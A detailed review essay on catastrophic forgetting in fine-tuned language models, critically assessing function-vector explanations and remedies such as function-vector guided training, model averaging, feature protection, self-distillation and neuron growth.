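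This argument relies on treating a shift in the vector as equivalent to a shift in which function the prompt activates, as Jiang and colleagues do in the slides for their talk. But training could change the vector and the later layers together, so that the new vector triggers the old skill as well as the old vector did. Comparing vectors before and after training can't rule out this possibility or damage to the later layers, so the case for overshadowing depends on what happens when researchers change the vector themselves.

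### Similarity and test scores

After each training task, Jiang and colleagues extracted the function vector for every test task again and computed its cosine similarity to the original. In the smaller Llama 2, this similarity generally rose and fell with the test score. They give the example of HellaSwag without worked examples during the summarization series, where a straight line through the data accounts for 87% of the variation in the score ($R^2 = 0.873$).

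This $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems. A series has five tasks, so the line is fitted to at most six points. The same figure in the paper covers sixteen such comparisons (four tests, two series and two kinds of prompt), but the text gives an $R^2$ for only one.

The appendix has better evidence. For each test, Jiang and colleagues plotted 40 scores with five examples, taken from various models, series and stages of training. On HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and Alpaca, scores were lower where the function vectors were less similar. In the same kind of plot, two simpler measures tracked the scores much less closely: the similarity of the last layer's activity before and after training, and the distance between the old and new weights.

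That comparison matters because almost anything inside a model drifts during training, and if scores mostly decline over the same period, the drift will correlate with the decline even if the two are unrelated. But the distance between old and new weights also drifts, and it predicted forgetting poorly. So function vectors probably carry information specific to the task. The 40 points are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because many come from successive stages of the same run.

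Object Count showed no correlation. Jiang and colleagues say that no forgetting occurs on this test, which would explain the result, but their own scores don't support this. With five examples, Llama 3 fell from 49.5 to 19.8 on Object Count after the second mixed series and to 23.6 after the second generation series. The smaller Llama 2 lost 7.4 points after the sentiment series. Unless the plot leaves out most such runs, there was forgetting on this test that function-vector similarity did not track.

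The 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues contains another exception, in which the CommonsenseQA vector stayed stable. A model can therefore have forgotten something even when the similarity is high, though a low similarity may still be a fair warning of forgetting.

They also looked at whether function vectors can predict forgetting before it happens. They compared the vector of the test task with the vector of the task the model was about to learn, both taken from the model just before training. The less similar the two vectors were, the more the model later forgot. Earlier research on smaller networks had found the opposite, that similar tasks interfered with each other more.

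They suggest that a large model has enough capacity to build new functions out of old ones without overwriting them. A very different task then adds a very different function, which makes it harder for the model to find the right one later. This is a guess, and the evidence for it is a set of color-coded grids for the smaller Llama 2, with no number for how strong the relationship is. Tasks with dissimilar vectors probably also require different answer formats, which alone could lower the scores. Last-layer similarity between the two tasks showed no clear relationship with forgetting.

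*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) predicts which individual questions a model will forget, using gradients instead of function vectors. A gradient is the direction in which a question or a training example would push the model's weights. When the gradients of an old question and a new example conflict, learning the example should make the model worse at the question. Among the MMLU questions with some conflict, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model forgot 137 in the third with the strongest conflict and 4 in the third with the weakest. On CommonsenseQA, it forgot 102 and 10. Function vector similarity can't show which questions the model will forget, because a function vector describes a whole task.

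### The heads that carry the vector

As in 2024, all these comparisons use the same ten heads, although other heads may become more important during training. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the search for the heads with the largest causal effects as the smaller Llama 2 was trained on the summarization series. They found that the set changed slowly and the original heads kept most of their importance, which they took as a reason to keep using fixed positions.

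The paper's lists of heads partly support this. There are six lists of fifteen heads, apparently one for the original model and one for each of the five stages after it. One head in layer 14 ranks first in all six, and two heads in layer 11 are always in the top five. The rest of the ranking is less stable, and one list includes three heads from the first layer that appear in none of the others.

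Each list includes only five to seven of the ten heads borrowed from Todd and colleagues, and three of the ten appear in no list. A head in layer 6 is in all six lists but isn't part of the vector. The function vector for this model therefore includes some heads that seem to matter little for these tasks and omits others that matter more. This adds noise to the similarity scores and may be one reason they don't track forgetting more closely.

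For Llama 3 and Mistral, Jiang and colleagues ran their own search for heads on 15 datasets, and some of those they found are very late in the model. One of Llama 3's ten is in the last of its 32 layers, where only one perceptron can still act on its output. Because no later layers can use information about the task, this head is more likely to be promoting the answer directly. If so, part of Llama 3's "function vector" reflects answers rather than tasks.

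The heads may also move slowly only in this kind of training, which changes few weights. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) reports a much larger shift after standard fine-tuning on an entailment task, with a similarity of 0.28 and only 2 of the top 10 heads shared with the original model.

### Adding the old vector and subtracting the new one

The intervention tests come closer to showing what causes forgetting. In one, Jiang and colleagues took the function vector for a test task from the original model and injected it into the tuned model while it answered questions without examples. This should restore the score if the old skill is only overshadowed. On HellaSwag, it raised the smaller Llama 2's score by an average of 7.3 points during the summarization series. The model had lost 8.94 points by the end of that series. The two figures are similar, but they aren't directly comparable because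 the gain is an average over stages and the loss is measured at the end.

In the other test, they subtracted the vector of the task the model had just learned. This should help if the new task's vector is interfering with the old one. After the sentiment series, subtraction raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1, about halfway back to the original 57.9.

Subtraction is in one respect the more interesting test, because the vector of a sentiment task contains no information about how to answer HellaSwag questions. If removing it improves HellaSwag performance, the most natural explanation is that the vector was interfering, as overshadowing predicts. It is hard to see how removing a vector could repair a skill that training had destroyed.

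The starting score of 39.5 doesn't match the paper's own tables, which show that after the sentiment series, the smaller Llama 2 scored 47.37 on HellaSwag without examples and 24.21 with five. Perhaps the intervention experiments used different prompts or settings. But if 47.37 is the right baseline, subtraction improved the score by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. It would also help to test subtracting the vector of an unrelated task. Function vectors for different tasks may have a lot in common, and removing the common part could change the model's answers for reasons unrelated to the new task.

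The 7.3-point gain from adding the vector has a different weakness. Jiang and colleagues tried adding it at five layers (3, 6, 9, 12 and 15) and reported the best result, which makes even a useless vector look helpful. Suppose a vector changed 38 of the 190 answers at random, with each equally likely to end up right or wrong. The score would typically move about 3 points up or down, and the best of five independent tries would show an average gain of nearly 4 points. Averaging over stages of training doesn't remove this bias, because it is present at every stage. The reported gain is larger than 4 points, so some of it is probably real, but the true effect may be a good deal smaller than 7.3 points. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would remove the bias.

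A more basic problem is that function vectors also help models that have forgotten nothing, such as the original Llama 2 in the 2024 experiments. The tuned model would therefore improve whether or not it had a hidden skill to recover.

To test for overshadowing, we need to compare the two models when both have the vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model scores 58 alone and 66 with the vector, while the tuned model scores 49 alone and 56 with the vector. With the vector in both, the tuned model is still 10 points behind, so its ability to carry out the task must have declined, even though the vector seems to recover 7 of the 9 lost points if we look only at the tuned model. In the formula, supplying the task to both models fixes $\theta$, so only $P(y \mid \theta, x)$ can explain the difference. If the tuned model also scored 66 with the vector, the skill would be intact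 and the case for overshadowing would be strong.

A rise in accuracy doesn't even show that the vector triggered the intended skill. A forum post, *The imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B, which the researchers hadn't tuned further. They extracted vectors for tasks such as "name the month three months later" from prompts in which only a few different months appeared. Injecting the worst of these vectors raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%. But 95% of the answers were a month next to the one in the question, whatever the size of the step, and accuracy rose because a neighboring month is sometimes the right answer. On a multiple-choice test, a vector could similarly raise the score by restoring the form of the answer.

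Both interventions also used only the smaller Llama 2, so the causal evidence is much narrower than the 21 runs behind the table. It makes overshadowing a plausible cause of part of that model's decline on HellaSwag. It doesn't establish that overshadowing is the main cause of forgetting across models and tasks, because neither test measures how much of the decline would remain if the model had the right vector. Jiang and colleagues also offer evidence from a training method that limits how far function vectors can shift.

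## Training that holds function vectors in place

If models forget because their function vectors shift, training that prevents the shift should reduce forgetting. Jiang and colleagues (2025) based a method called function-vector guided training on this idea. It adds two penalties to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. One keeps the outputs of the ten function-vector heads close to their old values. The other pushes the model to do the new task with abilities it already has. Both use only data from the new task, so a developer can apply them without the data used to train the model's older abilities.

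### The three terms of the loss

Jiang and colleagues first rank the attention heads by their causal effect on tasks held out from the later training. For each task, they average a head's output over 100 examples and measure the head's causal effect on 20 others. They select the ten heads with the largest average effects and keep that selection for the whole series of training tasks.

When a new task $t$ arrives, they extract its function vector $v_t$ from 200 of its examples. They also keep a frozen copy of the model from just before the task. If $M$ is the model in training and $M'$ is the frozen copy, training minimizes

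$$L = L_{LM} + \alpha_1 L_{FV} + \alpha_2 L_{KL}$$

with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.08$, which they picked from six values between 0.02 and 2.

$L_{LM}$ is the ordinary loss, $-\log P_M(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the right answer. It falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability, and it is the only term that uses the right answers.

$L_{FV}$ compares the ten heads' outputs in the two models on the same prompt:

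$$L_{FV} = \sum_{(\ell, j)\,\in\,\text{top heads}} \big\| a^{M'}_{\ell j}(x) - a^{M}_{\ell j}(x) \big\|^2$$

This term helps keep task inference from changing. Without it, training could shift the heads' outputs towards the new task, and prompts for older tasks might then produce the wrong function vector. Because the prompts $x$ all come from the new task, the method relies on the heads' outputs also staying stable on other prompts. Jiang and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B and found that the function vectors for their general tests shifted less with this method.

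$L_{KL}$ compares the two models' predictions:

$$L_{KL} = KL\big(P_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{M'+v_t}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $M'+v_t$ is the frozen copy with the function vector added at layer 9. The vector supplies the task, so the output of $M'+v_t$ estimates how the old model would do the new task with its existing abilities. Pulling $M$ towards that output helps prevent it from developing a separate function for the new task, which could overshadow the old ones. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 method had a similar term that used the current model instead of the frozen copy. The method also used a fading injection instead of the penalty on the heads.

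Both penalties apply at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. This token may be the entire answer if the task is to label sentiment, but it is a small part of a summary.

### One training step in numbers

As an invented example, take a model with a single function-vector head whose output has two numbers, and a vocabulary of two tokens, of which the first is the right answer. Before the task the head's output on some prompt was (1, 2), and now it is (1.3, 1.6). The penalty on the head is

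$$L_{FV} = 0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$$

The model now gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the frozen copy with the vector gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The other two terms are

$$L_{KL} = 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} = 0.311, \qquad L_{LM} = -\log 0.6 = 0.511$$

and the total is 0.511 + 1 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.311 = 0.786.

The next update is meant to lower all three terms at once. The ordinary loss and the KL term both push up the probability of the right answer, while the penalty pulls the head back toward (1, 2). If the head moved because that helped with the new task, training has to improve the model in another way. Llama 2 7B has 1,014 other heads that the penalty doesn't directly affect.

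The KL term can conflict with the ordinary loss. Once the model gives the right answer a probability above 0.9, the ordinary loss keeps falling but the KL term rises again, reaching 0.071 at a probability of 0.99. The conflict is worse if the old model can't do the new task even with the vector, because the KL term then pulls the model towards wrong answers. The KL term's low weight of 0.08 limits the damage.

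### Results on three models

Jiang and colleagues added the penalties to four existing training methods. The 2024 experiments had also used three of them: LoRA with one addition per task (incremental LoRA), O-LoRA and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The fourth, InsCL, is a replay method, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into later training. According to Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Training Prompt Matters*, InsCL uses a language model to select good and varied examples.

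The training data consisted of four series: the first classification, generation and mixed series from the previous experiments, and a series of six TRACE tasks. Llama 2 7B was trained on each series with all four methods, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with only incremental LoRA and replay, which makes 32 comparisons. The general ability scores average six tests, not the four used for the earlier forgetting results, so the two sets of averages aren't comparable. Without examples, the original Llama 2 7B averages 49.85 on these six tests and 42.22 on the earlier four.

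The table shows averages over the four series, with the score after adding the penalties to the right of each arrow.

| Model | Training method | General tests, no examples | General tests, five examples | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None (original model) | 49.9 | 54.4 | |
| | Incremental LoRA | 46.7 → 50.9 | 33.5 → 54.2 | 49.7 → 54.7 |
| | EWC | 43.3 → 50.1 | 38.8 → 54.6 | 53.2 → 51.3 |
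| | O-LoRA | 43.5 → 50.4 | 30.3 → 54.6 | 49.0 → 52.6 |
| | Replay | 46.5 → 50.3 | 40.6 → 51.5 | 55.6 → 55.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | None (original model) | 56.6 | 60.6 | |
| | Incremental LoRA | 48.9 → 54.1 | 48.7 → 56.6 | 45.7 → 49.8 |
| | Replay | 50.0 → 54.1 | 52.9 → 57.9 | 52.3 → 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None (original model) | 47.6 | 57.5 | |
| | Incremental LoRA | 48.1 → 48.9 | 48.6 → 55.7 | 51.7 → 54.5 |
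| | Replay | 44.4 → 48.0 | 50.8 → 55.4 | 55.7 → 56.2 |

On Llama 2 7B, the penalties raised general scores by an average of 5.44 points without examples and 17.52 points with five. The four methods alone had lowered these scores by 4.9 and 18.6 points, so the penalties brought the model back to about where it started. The few-shot score rose in all 32 comparisons. The average few-shot gain was smaller for Llama 3 (6.5 points) and Mistral (5.9 points). These models had also lost less, and the penalties recovered about two-thirds of the loss in Llama 3 and three-quarters in Mistral.

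The larger few-shot gains are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads. But ordinary training had also lowered the few-shot scores far more, so there was more to recover. Any method that reversed most of the loss would show the same pattern.

Two of the sixteen Llama 2 runs account for about a third of the total zero-shot gain. In one, EWC had fallen to 33.48 after the generation series, and in the other, O-LoRA had fallen to 36.96 after TRACE. With 190 questions per test, an average over six tests has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smallest zero-shot gains (0.29 and 0.98) could be chance. The few-shot gains on Llama 2 are well above that error.

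Jiang and colleagues also report two different few-shot gains for what seems to be the same run, Llama 2 7B with incremental LoRA on the generation series. The gain is 25.25 points in the main results and 18.97 in the comparison with model averaging. Their overall average of 17.52 matches the lower figure. Using the higher figure would raise the average to 17.92, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

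### Where the penalties cost something

The zero-shot score fell in three comparisons, all with Mistral. With incremental LoRA, it dropped by 2.41 points on the mixed series and 1.49 on TRACE, and with replay by 0.98 on TRACE. In all three, ordinary training had raised Mistral above its original score of 47.55, and the penalties removed some or all of that improvement. The drops are small enough that chance could explain them. Still, holding a model near its old state should block some improvements along with the losses.

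Scores on the new tasks fell in 9 of the 32 comparisons. By far the largest drop was 8.77 points, from 54.22 to 45.45, for Llama 2 trained on TRACE with EWC. Jiang and colleagues describe the effect on new tasks as negligible and don't discuss this case. EWC already restricts the weights, so adding two more penalties may have restricted them too much for the model to learn the new tasks well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same combination didn't lower new-task scores on the other three series.

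They do discuss Llama 3's drop of 2.8 points on the mixed series with replay. They attribute it to the stored examples pulling the weights in varied directions that conflict with the penalties. Llama 2 and Mistral also lost points in the same setting (2.22 and 0.84, respectively), which makes the explanation more plausible.

In the other 23 comparisons, the new-task score went up, by as much as 12.13 points for Llama 2 with incremental LoRA on TRACE. This score is measured at the end of a series of tasks, so it reflects both how well the model learned each task and how much it retained, and the results don't separate the two.

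### A simpler alternative: model averaging

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with model averaging, which trains a model as usual and then takes a weighted average of its weights before and after training. With LoRA this amounts to shrinking the change. If the old weights get a share $\lambda$, the average is

$$\lambda W_0 + (1-\lambda)(W_0 + BA) = W_0 + (1-\lambda)BA$$

They set the ratio to 0.2 but don't say which of the two models it refers to. If it is the old model's share, averaging removes a fifth of every change training made.

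The comparison covers nine runs: Llama 2 7B with incremental LoRA and with EWC, and Llama 3 8B with incremental LoRA, each on three series of tasks. Averaging raised general scores by 3.5 points without examples in the prompt and by 8.9 with five, while the penalties raised them by 5.7 and 15.9. Jiang and colleagues conclude that averaging does better on the new tasks. It did in five of the nine runs, but the mean gain on those tasks was 1.8 points for both methods.

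So averaging achieved more than half of the benefit without using function vectors, and it took one multiplication after training. The comparison was also a little uneven, because the penalty strengths were tuned but the paper reports only one averaging ratio. Giving the old model a larger share of the average might have recovered more general ability, though it would probably have lowered performance on the new tasks somewhat.

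Averaging also reduced the shift in function vectors. Jiang and colleagues see this as support for their account, because a method with a different design also kept the vectors stable and reduced forgetting. But anything that keeps the whole model closer to its old state will tend to do both, whether or not one causes the other. The method in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, for example, has no penalty on function vectors, yet their similarity to the original stayed at 0.95.

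### What could explain the gains

The two penalties together reduce forgetting in these models, but Jiang and colleagues didn't run the controls needed to tell whether stable function vectors are the reason. They report no results with only one of the penalties, and none with a penalty on ten randomly chosen heads.

The KL term alone could account for much of the reduction in forgetting. Without the function vector, it penalizes departures from the old model's predictions on the new task's prompts, which is essentially Learning without Forgetting. That method did well in the 2024 experiments but isn't among the 2025 baselines. Testing the KL term without the vector would show what the vector contributes.

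Other work also finds that simply keeping a model close to its old version does much to reduce forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on earlier data, and reports that holding those outputs steady during fine-tuning reduces it. A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training then takes many more steps.

Scores on the new tasks usually rose here, although a model that stays close to its old state might be expected to learn less. Model averaging, which only shrinks the update, raised them by just as much. A smaller update for a late task can protect performance on the tasks that came before it, and this may outweigh what the model fails to learn.

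The control with random heads matters because restricting one part of a model also affects the parts that depend on it. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) illustrates this with a test on KoAlpaca, a Korean instruction dataset. Freezing the attention weights removed 42.7% of the forgetting in a model with 410 million parameters and 30.2% in one with 1.4 billion. These figures can include forgetting that takes place outside attention, because freezing a large group of weights also prevents changes it would have caused further on. As a result, the shares for different groups add up to more than 100%. A fair test compares groups of the same size. For function vectors, it would apply an equally strong penalty to ten other heads in the same layers with outputs of similar magnitude.

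This kind of control can show that the choice of target matters. *Fora* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that protects the directions in activation space that an ability uses, which it finds by running the model on unlabeled inputs for that ability. An alternative is to protect the directions in which the weights are largest. A controlled comparison indicated that the improvement came from the choice of directions, not just from protecting some. Function-vector heads might pass an equivalent test, but the 2025 results are not enough to tell.

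### Holding finer features in place

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) criticize function-vector guided training for protecting something coarse, since a function vector represents a whole task. They add that the method has no term to ensure that the features the new task needs can change. They instead protect individual features, which they find with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept.

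Their loss adds a penalty when features unrelated to the new task drift too far and another when features the task uses move too little. One version needs no data from earlier tasks. It stores a 197-kilobyte record of the relevant features for each task, whereas EWC stored 6.5 gigabytes in the same setting.

Ning and colleagues also measured how much protecting one task restricts the features of others. The unintended restriction was 91 to 96% as strong as the intended one when they protected weights, and 43 to 61% as strong when they protected features. This is direct evidence that protecting features instead of weights can make a method more selective. The practical benefit is less certain. Without stored data, their method had the best average performance on TRACE among comparable methods, but with Gemma 2 9B its lead over EWC was within the variation between repeated runs.

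In *SAE-FD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a sparse autoencoder, but they store the model's activity on sample inputs from each earlier task and train later versions to reproduce the same features. Their best model lost an average of only 0.46 points on earlier tasks in TRACE. This method is closer to replay than to function-vector guided training because a developer has to keep samples from every task.

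### Training a model on its own in-context behavior

Besides preventing forgetting, the KL term in function-vector guided training teaches the model a task by training it to match the outputs that the model's earlier version would produce with the right function vector added. Several later methods also use a model's existing abilities to train it, but in other ways.

Shi and colleagues hold function vectors in place through the wording of the training prompt. Before each new task, they generate 20 paraphrases of the instruction and train with the one on which the model already has the lowest loss. For Llama 2 7B with incremental LoRA, this reduced forgetting of earlier training tasks in all four of their series, by 0.49 to 3.27 points. When they instead chose the paraphrase with the highest loss, forgetting increased in all eight comparisons. Jiang and colleagues have no such reverse test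 of their mechanism.

They used many of the same baselines but didn't include function-vector guided training, and scores from the two papers can't safely be compared. With incremental LoRA, their Llama 2 7B finished a generation series with a new-task score of 35.88, while Jiang and colleagues report 19.35 for a series of the same name. That difference is far larger than any change the penalties made to this score in that series.

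In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) put worked examples in the prompt and record the outputs of all the model's attention layers as it answers. They then remove the examples and train the model to produce the same outputs from the question alone, before ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers. Function-vector guided training uses one average vector per task, from ten heads, while IA2 matches the outputs of every attention layer on every training question.

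With four training examples, this preparation raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on movie-review sentiment from 65.2% to 90.4%, compared with 85.4% for in-context learning. On grade-school math problems, it raised accuracy from 70.9% to 73.6%, still below the 76.4% for in-context learning. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on the sentiment task also fell from 0.22 to 0.06.

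A comparison by Mishra and colleagues bears on the doubts about function-vector guided training. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model to match only the output probabilities it gives when the prompt contains examples. On the math problems this scored 36.1%, against 28.2% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers and 37.0% for training that also matched the model's internal activity, so matching the outputs alone gave most of the improvement. On the sentiment task, matching the activity led by 66.9% to 55.9%, but its results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 18.4 points) that the lead is unreliable. They leave the effect on forgetting to future work.

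*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in a model trained on its own predictions. The teacher is the model with a demonstration of the task in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the demonstration. The student generates answers and learns from the teacher's predictions on them. This method gave higher accuracy on new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning and much less forgetting, and a single model could learn several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same kind of teacher but applies it to the correct answers in the training data, so the student doesn't have to generate new ones.

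The KL term of Jiang and colleagues has almost the same structure, except that its teacher receives the task from an injected function vector. A demonstration in the prompt can also convey the task, without a search for heads or a choice of layer, and it can affect every token of the answer. Running both kinds of teacher on the same tasks would show whether the function vector improves on a demonstration.

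## Remedies that limit which weights are trained

Function-vector guided training penalizes unwanted changes in what a model computes. A more direct approach is to choose in advance which weights to train. Two studies from 2026 do this without a function-vector penalty. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues enlarge the model's perceptrons and train only the added weights. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee keep the model the same size and train only one kind of matrix in its attention heads.

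### Copying neurons without changing the output

A perceptron has an input matrix $W_1$ and an output matrix $W_2$. Multiplying a token's vector $x$ by $W_1$ gives the activity of several thousand neurons, and a function called ReLU then sets negative activity to zero. Multiplying the result, $Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_1)$, by $W_2$ gives the output $YW_2$, a vector that is added to the residual stream.

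Adila and colleagues double the number of neurons. They place a copy of $W_1$ next to the original, so every neuron now has a twin with the same activity. They also copy $W_2$ and halve both versions. The output of the enlarged perceptron is

$$[\,Y\;\;Y\,]\begin{bmatrix}\tfrac12 W_2\\[2pt] \tfrac12 W_2\end{bmatrix} = \tfrac12 YW_2 + \tfrac12 YW_2 = YW_2$$

which is exactly what it was before. For example, a neuron with an activity of 6 and an output weight of 0.5 contributes 3. After the copying there are two such neurons, each with an output weight of 0.25, and they contribute 1.5 each. The same works for any number of copies if the output weights are divided by that number, but two copies gave the best balance between performance and size.

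In the default version of the method, training changes only the copies, and all the original weights stay fixed, including those of the attention heads. Expanding every layer adds about 60% to the model's weights. Because the new neurons start as copies, they already respond to the same inputs as the old ones.

The equation guarantees that the model behaves as before only until the first training step. The frozen neurons supply half of the perceptron's old output, and the other half comes from the copies, which can change. If training reduced the output of the copy in the example to zero, the contribution would fall from 3 to 1.5 even though every original weight was still frozen. The design therefore doesn't ensure that the model keeps its old abilities, so only testing can show whether it does.

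For mathematical reasoning, Adila and colleagues use a second version that trains the whole enlarged input matrix, old and new, and freezes the whole output matrix, because earlier work suggests that factual knowledge is stored in the output matrix. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) gives a related argument for the same choice in models that also take images. The output matrix writes directly into the residual stream, so freezing it should limit general drift in the model's predictions.

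### Results on Gemma 3

Adila and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, separately on entailment (judging whether one statement follows from another), English-to-French translation, science questions and math problems. They measured forgetting by testing the model throughout fine-tuning on WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which it chooses between two options to fill a gap in a sentence.

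Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on entailment or translation reduced WinoGrande accuracy to near zero. Growth kept accuracy close to its original level, and scores on the new tasks were about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Results were similar for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters.

Adila and colleagues ran ordinary fine-tuning as a trial, ranked the layers by how much their weights had changed, and enlarged only the top 9 or 10. This worked as well as enlarging every layer and roughly halved the number of weights to train, although the trial run requires extra computation.

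The number of layers that need to be enlarged for a task seems to depend on how widely the task changes the model. In ordinary fine-tuning, the most complex weight changes were in the early layers for entailment, the middle to late layers for translation, and nearly all layers for math. Math also benefited most from enlarging more layers. As more layers were enlarged, WinoGrande accuracy gradually fell in the version that trains the old input weights, but stayed within 2% in the default version, which freezes them. Freezing these weights therefore seems to help.

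Enlarging the attention heads or adding new ones worked less well than enlarging the perceptrons. Enlarging the heads and perceptrons together was no better than enlarging the perceptrons alone.

### A score near zero on a two-option test

Choosing between the two options at random would get about half of the WinoGrande questions right. A score near zero therefore suggests that the fine-tuned model had stopped naming either option. Adila and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its text matches the right answer exactly, so a response that gives the right option in different words gets no credit.

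In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a model with 13 billion parameters, on an entailment task with the answers "True" and "False". After 300 training steps, they gave it trivia questions with one worked example in the prompt, and 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers to more than 99% of requests to translate English into German.

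WinoGrande scores can hold up when the form of the answer doesn't matter. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on a tool-use task at a fairly high learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Scores on tests that require free text fell from 73.3 to 40.1 for following instructions and from 64.0 to 47.4 for writing code. The WinoGrande score, for which the model only had to choose between fixed options, rose from 71.0 to 73.3.

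That was a different model and task, so it doesn't prove that Gemma retained its common-sense ability. But a broken answer format is the more likely explanation for a score near zero, and in that case the old skill was at least partly overshadowed rather than overwritten. Growth clearly preserved the model's ability to answer in the right form. Comparing the probabilities that the ordinarily fine-tuned model gives to the two options could show whether it also lost knowledge.

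### What happened to the function vectors

Adila and colleagues compared the function vectors and the ten heads with the largest causal effects before and after training:

| Training task | Method | Top-10 heads still in the top 10 | Function-vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Ordinary fine-tuning | 2 | 0.28 |
| | Growth | 5 | 0.95 |
| Translation | Ordinary fine-tuning | 3 | 0.58 |
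| | Growth | 5 | 0.76 |

Growth preserved the function vectors better in both cases, but by much less for translation. Accuracy on WinoGrande collapsed at a similarity of 0.58 and barely fell at 0.76, so small differences in similarity can accompany very large differences in accuracy.

The paper doesn't specify which task these vectors represent. If they represent the training task, a low similarity could mean only that the model had learned a new way to do that task, and it would be weak evidence about older abilities. The similarity of 0.95 would still show that a model can learn entailment well without its function vector changing direction much.

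A change in the ranking of heads by causal effect is not evidence that training changed the heads themselves. Growth changes no attention weights, yet five of the top ten heads lost their places. A head's causal effect depends not only on its own weights but also on the residual stream it reads, which the trained perceptrons in earlier layers have altered, and on what later layers do with its output.

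Some of the turnover may also be noise. Gemma 3 1B has only 104 attention heads, and the lower places in the top ten could go to heads with small and similar effects. Two random sets of ten would share about one head on average, so the two heads left after ordinary entailment training are not far above chance. Ranking the untrained model's heads twice, on different prompts, would show how stable the list is before training.

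### Why the shift was larger than with LoRA

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the important heads changed only slowly. Several differences could explain why ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma changed them so much more.

The most obvious difference is how much of the model could change. Jiang and colleagues trained only small LoRA additions, while ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma changed every weight. However, *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) cites earlier research in which LoRA reduced forgetting only to the extent that it also reduced learning, and at high rank sometimes caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

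The learning rate was also ten times higher for Gemma, at 0.001 compared with 0.0001, and Gemma has 1 billion parameters, while the other models had 7 to 13 billion. But size may matter less than one would expect. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama models on MMLU with their most damaging settings, scores on other tests fell by an average of 24.0 points for a 1-billion-parameter model and 33.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller model had the higher learning rate. They also found severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

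Finally, the two groups may have measured different things. Jiang and colleagues summed the outputs of the same ten heads before and after training. Adila and colleagues seem to have selected the top ten again in each model, although their description leaves some doubt. If so, similarity can fall even when no head has changed its output. Suppose the vector is the sum of two heads' outputs, (3, 0) and (0, 1), which is (3, 1). If a third head with an output of (0, 2) replaces the first after training, and all outputs stay the same, the sum becomes (0, 3). The similarity of the two sums is only 0.32.

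The 0.28 therefore can't be compared directly with the similarities Jiang and colleagues report. Measuring Gemma's vectors with a fixed set of heads would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of heads.

### Growth, or just a smaller change?

Adila and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method and reported no results for ordinary fine-tuning at a lower rate. This matters because forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate. Joshi and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU for two passes through the data. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the model gained 4.3 points on MMLU and lost an average of 24.0 points on other tests. At 0.00002, with smaller batches, it gained 6.2 points and lost 2.7.

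The learning rate for Gemma was ten times the higher of these. Learning rates don't transfer exactly from one setup to another, but ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma might well have caused much less forgetting at a lower rate. The growth method's lead could then be considerably smaller. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, the settings that preserved old abilities usually gave up little on the new task, but not always. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, the gentler setting reduced the loss on other tests from 25.9 points to 1.6, but it also reduced the gain on the new task from 22.6 points to 18.2.

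Growth also makes updates gentler. Adila and colleagues trained with the Adam optimizer, whose step size depends little on the overall size of the gradient. Because the output weights are halved, a step on a copied input weight initially changes the perceptron's output about half as much as the same step would in the original model. The attention heads don't change at all. Some of the protection may therefore come from changing the model less, as in model averaging, rather than from adding capacity.

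Freezing the old weights is not enough to prevent forgetting. Adila and colleagues also tried freezing the original weights and adding new layers that started at zero. The model still forgot badly, and it forgot more with each layer they added. They conclude that starting the new weights as copies of existing ones protects the old abilities. That may be right, but as they describe it, the comparison changes both the starting values and where the new weights go, since it adds layers instead of widening existing ones.

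Restricting training can also reduce forgetting simply by preventing learning. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an experiment that trained one group of weights at a time on data that included new facts:

| Weights trained | Learning of new facts | Retention of old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Input side of the perceptrons | 0.242 | 0.883 |
| Output side of the perceptrons | 0.086 | 0.918 |

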